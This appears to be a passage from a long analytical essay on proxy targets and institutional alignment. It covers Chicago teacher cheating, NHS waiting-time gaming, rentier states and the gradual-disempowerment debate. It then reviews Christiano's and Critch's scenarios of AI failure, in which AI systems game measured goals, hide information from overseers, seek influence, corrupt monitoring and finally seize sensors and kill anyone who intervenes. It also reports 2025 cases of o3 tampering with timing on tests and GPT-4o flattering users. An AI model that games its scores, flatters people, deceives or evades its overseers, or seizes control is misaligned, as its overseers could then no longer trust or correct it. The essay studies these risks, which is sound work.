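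Revising the proxy is not enough to make it safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a robot could destroy much of something valuable for a trivial gain in its score, and that the only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. Revision works in their model if the robot wastes nothing, the proxy covers whatever people currently care about most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Speed is also one reason Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives and monitoring will work on AI agents.

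*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, describes conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when the agent cares about all the attributes that people do.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Schools provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to a target. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year.

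Jacob and Levitt examined every answer that pupils gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, looking for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating together. One was a jump in scores one year followed by little growth, or a fall, the next. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easy ones. In most classrooms the two signs were largely unrelated. But big jumps in scores were much more common among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

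In 2002 the school system let the researchers test their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city's average gain of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank to 12.6. Classrooms with big gains but ordinary answer patterns, where the researchers expected to find good teachers, had gained 20.6 points on the ordinary test and 21.1 on the retest.

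Cheating also increased under pressure. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. Before allowing for these policies, the chance that a classroom cheated on any one test was about 1.1%. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, probation raised that chance by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. Classrooms one standard deviation above average, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. Probation had its effect through threat alone, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

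These results support Goodhart and Campbell, but they don't show that the tests did more harm than good. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that holding schools accountable can raise achievement. Most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, although the method would have missed many milder cases. When the researchers tested it by altering six answers for half of a class, it detected the changes less than 60% of the time.

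### Waiting times in English hospitals

Between 2001 and 2005 the British government gave each of England's National Health Service trusts (the local organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services) an annual rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe the ratings as naming and shaming. Managers whose trusts missed key targets also risked dismissal.

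The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. According to official figures, almost nobody in England in March 2003 had waited more than a year for a planned admission. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted the same system.

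Some of the reported improvement did not happen. Bevan and Hood report that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients outside in queues of ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for moving patients from trolleys to beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

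In the worst case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Appointments played the same role here as hours in the ten-hour example, but neglecting the unmeasured task did much more harm.

Nobody knows how much of the overall gain was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Officially, 96% of emergency patients were through within four hours in 2004/05, but in a survey of patients the figure was only 77%. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients did report an improvement, although a smaller one than the government claimed.

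Carol Propper and three other economists looked for the harm more systematically in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010). They compared changes in England with changes in Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not put the same pressure on managers. For example, if the share of patients waiting a long time had fallen by ten percentage points in England and two in Scotland, they would attribute eight points to the targets, assuming that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They found that the targets reduced waiting times in England, with no clear sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

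This is better evidence about the average patient than a collection of scandals is, and it suggests that the targets were worth having. It is weaker evidence about harms that hospitals didn't record well. The target caused twenty-five people to lose their sight, which is far worse than a long wait, but so few cases would hardly change a national figure.

The English hospitals also nearly pass the causal test for having a goal. Their managers kept finding new ways to meet the target, and at the eye clinic the hospital followed the target even when it conflicted with patients' health. But a manager who wanted to keep her job would have done the same. The goal was also not really the hospital's own, since a minister could replace it by announcing a different target.

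### When a proxy holds

A proxy is more likely to stay reliable when someone independent checks it. Jacob and Levitt thought Chicago could greatly reduce the cheating they studied at fairly low cost, by using safeguards like those the Educational Testing Service uses for the American university admissions exams, the SAT and GRE. Cheating was about 50% more likely in classrooms where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The checker must also be willing to find problems. Soviet supervisors were held responsible for the same figures as the factories they inspected, so they often knowingly let false reports pass, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the British government preferred not to look for problems.

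Adding measures can help if they cover what the first one missed. Counting follow-up appointments as well as new ones would probably have exposed the trouble at the eye clinic. But some of the gaps are things that nobody measures well. The star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, yet one study found no relation between the ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

Professional norms protect the part of the work that isn't measured. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, reported its own run of bad results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government could withdraw its status. But at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, staff did not conceal the very high death rate among children who had heart surgery, and the deaths still continued for years before they became a public scandal. Norms therefore work better alongside measurement than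 in place of it.

Heavy pressure weakens those norms. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, because honest managers see that they lose out by reporting honestly and begin to game the figures too. Sharp cut-offs make this worse, since a school just below the line can gain a great deal by changing a few answers. If a slightly better score brought only a slightly better reward, an honest teacher would lose less by leaving the answer sheets alone.

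## How far existing institutions diverge from what people want

Pressure on English hospitals to cut waiting times shortened them, but it also caused at least 25 patients to lose their sight. A list of such failures leaves out the benefits, so it cannot show how well institutions serve people overall. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with human interests at present. They don't try to measure this, but they offer an explanation of why these systems serve people at all, and social scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence that bears on that explanation.

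Their explanation is that people influence institutions in two ways. The first is explicit, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies or choose employers whose work they approve of. The second is implicit alignment, which arises because institutions cannot run without human work and cooperation. A dictator who wants tanks needs steelworkers, for example, so he has a reason to feed them and teach their children to read, even if nobody can vote him out.

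### Six claims

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* goes as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly aligned now, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate action and because these systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
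5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment can spread. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and the new law can bring it more profit.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Only claims 1 and 2 describe the present, but the others depend on them. Institutions might serve people mainly because of elections and laws, or mainly because institutions need people. Machines that did all the work would remove the main protection only in the second case. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that need matters more. They admit that its importance is hard to recognise, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without people. The best available evidence comes from places where an institution has needed people less than usual.

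### Spending and wages

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. So most production goes to things people choose to buy, and most buyers earn their money by working.

These figures show who pays and who earns, but not whether people get what they want. A packet of cigarettes counts towards the 70% even if the smoker has been trying to quit for years. Weber's point about effective demand also applies, since a household that spends $200,000 a year has ten times the influence of one that spends $20,000.

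Consumer spending has risen from a little over 60% of American output in the 1970s, even though labour's share of what non-farm businesses produce has fallen. By official figures, that share averaged about 64% in the second half of the twentieth century and was about 58% by the early 2010s. Households could spend more because they also live on dividends, pensions, government benefits and loans. People can therefore become less important as workers without becoming less important as customers. But a fall of six percentage points is weak evidence of what would happen if labour's share fell to nearly nothing, which is the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

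### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government gets its revenue largely from payments from abroad, usually for oil, instead of from taxes. Such a government can keep taxes low and buy off possible opponents, so it has less reason to bargain with its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a small-scale example of what happens when a government needs its people less.

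In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also describes a field experiment in which Laura Paler tested the reasoning about taxes more directly with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored their officials more closely when the experiment presented public money as taxes, but not when it presented it as a windfall.

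The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons, such as a history of absolute monarchy. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and accounted for lasting differences between countries. They found no sign that oil kept countries authoritarian.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, and foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing more than $100 worth per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as the rest. After 1980 the rest became democratic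 at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 per person count as oil producers.

This timing is good evidence for the rentier theory, because oil began to matter when governments started receiving the money. But democracy also spread through Latin America and eastern Europe after 1980, and it may not have reached the Gulf for reasons other than oil. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

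The results for existing democracies matter most to anyone worried about losing control of a government. Caselli and Tesei find that resource windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but have no effect on the political system in democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it began pumping oil in 1971, and it still is one. The research therefore gives reasonable support to the idea that a government's need for taxes helps people win control of it, but much less to the idea that people who already have control lose it once the government has another source of money.

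People can also lose control without being badly off. Ross has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would be without oil, and its government has used some of the money to pay for free schools and hospitals.

Workers gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to work and their employer cannot easily replace them. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all the work in its private sector, but they cannot vote, and until 2020 most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people but denied them nearly everything except what kept them alive and working.

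Governments that need people may also give them something other than what they want. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan, who found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars because frightened elites wanted to teach the poor to obey. The children learned to read, which was useful to them, but governments chose the lessons to serve the state.

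### Whose wishes become policy

The best-known study of whether a democratic government does what people want is Gilens and Page (2014), *Testing Theories of American Politics*. It covers 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens and Page compared support among middle-income people with support among people richer than 90% of the population, noted which interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. When they estimated these influences together, affluent people and business groups had a substantial effect on policy, while average citizens had almost none.

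Gilens and Page's result is less dramatic than newspaper reports that America was an oligarchy suggested. The affluent people in their study are those at the 90th percentile of income, who earn closer to what a dentist does than what a billionaire does. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the affluent and of middle-income people took the same side on about 90% of the policy questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bashir (2015) adds that the statistical method Gilens and Page used tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle.

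Counting wins can make two groups look closer in power than they are, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, and each failure counts as a win for the group that opposed the change. Suppose the affluent want 100 changes that the middle opposes and get 40 of them, while the middle wants another 100 that the affluent oppose and gets 25. The affluent are much better at getting changes made. But they also win the 75 disputes in which the middle's proposals fail, which gives them 115 wins out of 200 (57.5%), and the middle wins the other 85 (42.5%).

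Gilens and Page accept that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but they think this is mostly because the affluent want the same ones. A government that satisfies people by coincidence is still aligned with them under Kulveit and colleagues' definition, but less securely, since ordinary Americans would lose out if the affluent changed their minds.

A less disputed but in some ways more worrying result is that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the American government made it only about 43% of the time. The two chambers of Congress, the presidential veto and the courts make any change difficult. This sometimes protects people from bad laws, but it also preserves arrangements that almost nobody would choose now.

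### Leaded petrol and longer lives

In 1923 American filling stations began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking. The next year five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe.

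In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who did not work for the industry, argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970, and carmakers responded by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol, and a federal court upheld the order in 1976. Average blood lead levels fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after the fuel first went on sale.

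Implicit alignment did little to stop the harm from leaded gasoline. A child who loses a few IQ points can still grow up to hold a job and pay taxes, so neither employers nor the government had a pressing reason to notice. Consumer choice made the harm worse, because drivers wanted smooth engines and couldn't see the lead in the exhaust. Independent research, legislation and a court ruling ended the harm, with some help from carmakers who wanted to protect their catalytic converters.

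Over the same period, American life expectancy rose from just under 60 years to 76. The share of American babies who died before their first birthday fell from about one in ten at the start of the twentieth century to fewer than one in a hundred by the end. Almost everyone wants to live longer and see their children survive, so these gains are strong evidence that institutions were giving people much of what they wanted, even while one industry was poisoning them.

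A government can improve people's health even when they can't vote it out. In China, life expectancy rose from around 40 or less in 1949 to about 65 in 1980. But the same government caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because voters and newspapers force the government to act in time. A state can have good reasons of its own to vaccinate people and build clinics, but if Sen is right, people need some explicit control over it to protect them from its worst mistakes.

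Democracy does not guarantee good results either. The United States spends much more per person on health care than other rich countries, but its life expectancy is about four years lower.

### What keeps institutions in line

The evidence partly supports the claim that institutions diverge from what people want. Institutions in rich democracies give most people much of what they want, but the mechanisms that do this work better for some people than for others.

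| Mechanism | Whom it protects best | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to buy | People with money who can judge the product | Hidden harms, such as lead in petrol |
| Refusing to work | Workers who can leave and are hard to replace | Enslaved people and migrants who depend on one employer |
| The government's need for taxes | Taxpayers whose government has little other income | Authoritarian states with oil |
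| Elections | Majorities who want what the affluent want | Changes the affluent oppose; harms to children and foreigners |
| Soldiers and officials refusing orders | The groups that the state recruits from | Minorities that the recruits dislike |
| Courts, independent science and the press | People whose injury somebody can measure | Slow harms, which can last for decades before anyone acts |

Gains in life expectancy count against the claim that institutions in general don't serve people. But "fairly aligned" is too generous a description of how institutions treat migrant workers in Qatar, whose employers may still serve customers very well.

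### Whether people who are no longer useful lose control

Only some of these mechanisms depend directly on people being useful. If machines did all the work, a strike would threaten nobody, but people could still vote and sue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken too, because a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from ignoring an election. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the oil analogy to public finance. It argues that a state funded mostly by taxes on AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its citizens, and urges governments to pass such taxes before this happens.

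*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that people could lose their wages without losing control. Some people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. The notes therefore predict that a few people would hold most of the power, not that humans would lose it entirely. They estimate that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite a technical solution to alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page also found concentration the more robust conclusion.

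Retired people offer some support for the objection. Most no longer work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, account for about a third of American federal spending. They keep this money because they vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to retire one day. But the country still needs workers, so retired people's success doesn't show what would happen if it didn't.

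Owning capital may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and lost ground to entrepreneurs. Most people own far less than an aristocrat, and would depend on whatever the state chose to give them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would then have economic leverage over its citizens, reversing the usual relationship.

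The two sides' predictions for most people are more similar than they look. A citizen with no job, few assets and a vote that nobody has to respect is in much the same position whether a small elite has the power or nobody does. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the elite would lose control too. The critics seem to have the better case on this point, because a few dozen well-advised people could probably coordinate to protect themselves.

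*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the paper's model but disputes its starting conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits gradual scenarios with covering politics, culture and the economy together, but notes that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because millions of newly unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress.

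*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment, under which people must lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing decisions to them isn't enough. It may be hard to tell in advance whether people could regain their influence. The reasoning behind rentier theory implies that Saudis should have gained more say once their government began to need their money. The government introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020, after oil prices fell, but Saudis still cannot vote for a national government.

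## Christiano's accounts of how AI could worsen what institutions already do

Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, had earlier described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people might lose control of institutions that still seemed to serve them. In Part I, society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In Part II, AI systems that have gained influence stop cooperating, perhaps all at once. Christiano rejects the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. He adds that none of these concerns is new.

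### Part I: getting what people can measure

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would persuade him. Someone who instead wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't quickly measure whether their advice was good, so they have to understand why it is good.

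Christiano says that goals people can measure quickly are already much easier to pursue than other goals. Machine learning, in which a program improves by adjusting itself to examples or scores, would widen the gap because it can test a huge number of strategies against a score. He later explained that organisations with easily measured goals would find them easier to reach than before, and would come to control more of the world's resources, even if competition didn't increase. His argument combines Goodhart's law with selection pressure.

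One of Christiano's cases is policing. Suppose a police force gives an AI system two targets, fewer complaints and a public that feels safer. At first the system sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, which reduces burglaries and improves both figures. Then it finds easier methods. A victim who gets a soothing phone call is less likely to complain, and residents feel safer if they never hear about the force's failures. Christiano expects such systems to end up hiding information, suppressing complaints, and manipulating and coercing citizens. Sergeants who talk victims out of filing reports already do some of this, but they know only a few tricks, and a reporter can expose them by talking to the victims.

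People can repair the proxy for a while. The city could add an anonymous survey and forbid the system to contact anyone who answers it. But people have to understand how the system is cheating to write the right rule. As the cheating becomes harder to follow, the city has another AI system design better measures, and it can judge that system only by results, such as how many scandals reach the newspapers. The repair system then has its own proxy to exploit. Christiano thinks large-scale reform would eventually meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

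Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and educated people would disagree about whether the new systems were worse than the shareholders and corrupt officials they replaced. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) gives five reasons why people couldn't reverse course: no one can stop alone without falling behind, those who profit lobby against regulation, the harm is ambiguous, society comes to depend on the AI systems, and the systems resist. His closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because his rivals had them, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

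The first three reasons explain delay better than permanent loss. YouTube once recommended whatever people clicked on. Although clicks were profitable, it later changed its system to account for how satisfied people were. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's essay, thought dependence and resistance mattered most. The colonial example supports him, because the British could defend what they had taken.

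### Capable agents, not narrow tools

Some readers thought Part I was about narrow tools, such as a program that ranks news stories. They objected that a narrow tool couldn't suppress a hostile survey or plan an extortion that went undetected for months. That would take general reasoning, they argued, and people could presumably teach a system with general reasoning to pursue vaguer and better goals.

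Christiano replied that the systems in Part I understand the world in detail and can plan, and that he had never meant narrow tools. The people are the ones working by trial and error, because they choose among systems by their results without knowing how the systems reason. On this reading, the policing system knows that the mayor wants less crime but hides crime anyway, because training rewarded lower crime figures.

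This makes the story more coherent but the danger less like that of an ordinary bad target. A hospital manager who cancels follow-up appointments usually still cares somewhat about patients, while the policing system may optimize only for how things look.

Whether training would produce such a system depends on what the system learns from its examples. Suppose people train an AI on ratings they give one week after each task, and check its work again after a year, but care about how things stand in a hundred years. One critic expected the AI to learn something like "do what people ask", because early in training it would be too weak to fool anyone and obedience would be the easiest way to score well. Christiano thought it might equally learn "do what people will rate highly", and that a check after one year might not reveal which it had learned. He accepted that a good outcome was possible,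 and neither had decisive evidence.

Critics also doubted that institutions face enough pressure to hand over control. Politicians routinely ignore economists' advice on how to increase output, and the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves. These are good reasons to doubt that every institution would pursue its measurable targets as hard as possible. They are a weaker reply to Christiano's point about selection, which requires only that the institutions that do so grow faster.

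### A story in which every repair works

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the repairs in more detail. AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons programmes, and people stop understanding the designs. They judge by results instead, and see that the shares pay, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games.

Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages that would have revealed it. So people penalise a system whenever anyone later discovers a fraud. They also audit the auditors and add cameras and satellites. These measures work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that will look bad next year.

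But machines also build and run the cameras, and nobody can inspect the whole arrangement. Watchdog systems either reassure people or frighten them, depending on their training, and nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. In the end, machines seize the sensors and data centres and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene. They feed themselves favourable readings forever, so every measure still shows that all is well.

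The repairs fail because they all make a problem more likely to show up eventually in a report, but none of them leads a system to avoid problems that will never show up. The officials in the story are quite careful, which also counters the view that Part I depends on careless officials.

In Christiano's story, which he doesn't present as a forecast, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story somewhere around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thinks a messier collapse, in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere much earlier, is also likely. He thinks the story would be much less frightening if the change took decades instead of about three years, because people would have time to solve the problem.

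### Part II: patterns that seek influence

An influence-seeking pattern is any pattern of behaviour that tends to expand its own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Because such patterns tend to gain influence, they can come to dominate a large system if they appear and nobody suppresses them.

Training an AI model means searching through a vast number of possible models and keeping those that score well. Once these models understand the world well enough, one that wants influence will also score well, because it can see that a good score leads to wider use. Similarly, a corrupt official who wants promotion does excellent work while his superiors are watching.

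Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals make influence useful, whereas few match what the designers intended, so a random search might find influence-seekers more often. But training improves a system gradually, so the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

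Influence-seeking is hard to suppress because a system that seeks influence can learn from every test how to behave. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. To prevent this, developers need to know something the system doesn't, or be able to check something it can't control.

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is an example of that advantage between organisations. Its engineers wrote software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found higher emissions on the road, which led to the company's exposure in 2015. Volkswagen did not control the researchers' equipment and had not planned for their test. Christiano fears that AI systems could out-think the people testing them, who would then have to automate the tests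 and trust the systems that ran them.

An influence-seeker understands the rule it benefits from and can wait until that rule no longer matters, whereas Alchian's firms can succeed without knowing why.

Part II describes a point at which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start the collapse. It could also happen quietly. A general might give an order and find that nobody carries it out, and his response might depend on the same machines. Christiano admits that any precise version of this scenario is unlikely. He also worries that if people deal successfully with small failures, they may not get the medium-sized warning they would need before taking expensive precautions.

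### What Christiano says already exists

In both accounts, Christiano's claims about present institutions are more limited than the idea that AI would only speed them up, as the table shows.

| | What exists already | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Measured goals | They are easier to pursue, and institutions tend to favour them | A far wider search for strategies, which makes the gap larger |
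| Steering | Human reasoning and discussion have a strong influence on where society goes | Other reasoning that outcompetes it |
| Manipulation and lobbying | Companies lobby against the public interest, and agents mislead principals | Manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error |
| Influence-seeking | Some organisms, officials and companies | Many new candidates, some perhaps cleverer than those who police them |
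| Breakdown | Accidents and wars happen, and societies can often recover | Powerful systems that people probably can't remove afterwards |

Christiano accepts part of the divergence thesis, but he thinks people still have a good deal of control. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20% worse in expectation, allowing for the chance that people succeed. He called this one of the worst problems, but only a minority of the total shortfall from what humanity could achieve. If alignment failed as badly as it could, he would expect to lose nearly everything.

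### Critch's processes that run on anyone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people could lose control even if alignment research succeeds. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Critch calls such a process robust because it survives interruptions, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who fills each role. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

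His main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it lose business. The automated firms, which include mining, construction and manufacturing companies, increasingly trade with one another until they can operate without anyone outside the web. People get cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, while regulators can't keep up. Eventually people die out because the firms have used up resources they need to survive, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

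Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. In each version, competitive pressure acts as a control loop that replaces whatever is slow. He says treating this process as an agent would cause more confusion than it is worth, so his position fits the weaker form of the goal thesis, in which a system maintains an outcome without wanting anything. He thinks making each AI system loyal to its owner may not be enough, so he also wants people to reduce competitive pressure and find better ways for companies to cooperate.

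Christiano asked how a company aligned with its owners would stop serving them. Such a company would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then pay its owners or use its wealth as they wished. If the air were becoming unbreathable, a loyal automated chief executive would tell the board and help it look for a deal with other firms. Competition explains why companies invest a lot, but not why the proceeds never reach anybody.

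Christiano also denied that people already pursue alien goals together. He thought most production eventually turns into things people want, and that the world produces too few of them. Critch said he didn't believe people had mostly lost sight of their goals, but he thought they were on a slippery slope toward doing so. Many workers feel that their employers use them for ends they don't share. Christiano answered that this showed the economy serving some people better than others, which is a different complaint from saying that people together pursue alien goals.

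Critch's best answer describes a company whose automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer of them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they go ahead because their rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards can't agree to do it. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". If each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of the alignment that remained, practically none would be left at the end, assuming the losses accumulate and nobody corrects them.

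Christiano called the automated chief executive in this story plainly misaligned. A system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving away from what they want is a central example of what he is trying to prevent. This part of the dispute is partly about words, but he and Critch also disagree about the effects of speed. Christiano thinks a well-aligned system could act quickly without drifting, while Critch expects speed itself to make people lose some control.

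Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, pointed out that governments constrain how companies compete. The United States, its allies and China control a large share of the world's economy and nearly all its advanced computing. Their governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If loyal AI advisers told presidents and generals that the production web was about to kill them, those leaders would have the motive and the power to stop it, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take terrible risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

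Critch was less confident, putting the chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single AI. The American government took decades to get rid of leaded petrol, but nobody in power expected to die of it. Shulman's argument seems strong against slow extinction caused by otherwise obedient companies, but it doesn't work against Christiano's own stories, in which the advisers are misaligned too.

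### The arithmetic of saving less

Critch also worried that people who care about things other than growth would lose out to those who reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He said that if the average savings rate were 99% and his own were 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

The fall is actually smaller. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, then

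remaining share = 10,000^(95/99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

So he would lose about a third of his share. The economy would have to grow by a factor of about 28 million for his share to halve. The correct figure makes his point slightly stronger.

But the result depends heavily on the two rates being close. Christiano put the present global savings rate at about 25%. The table keeps the average at 99% and applies the same formula to people who save less.

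| Savings rate | Growth in their own wealth | Share they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | about 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

People who kept saving a quarter of their income would become ten times richer but lose nearly all their relative influence. Christiano replies that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost only a small part of a much larger economy. A household that spends 75% of its income today could keep the same standard of living on 5% once its income had grown 15-fold. But it would have to resist spending the rest, or rely on a government to tax and invest on its behalf.

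In the example, everyone also earns the same return. If companies that ignored their owners earned higher returns, the owners of loyal companies would hold a shrinking share of wealth even if they saved just as much. Wealth also protects people only if they can keep it, and Christiano thought that theft and war would be more dangerous than differences in saving.

### How the accounts compare with tests of AI systems

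Tests in 2025 supported Christiano's claim that a capable system can pursue a score while knowing that its users want something else. In June the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. For example, it might tamper with the timing when asked to make a program faster. When researchers asked it afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no all ten times.

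An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April of that year resembles the early part of Part I. The updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had done well on the company's usual tests, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The ratings failed as a proxy, as Christiano would expect, but people recognised the problem and fixed it easily.

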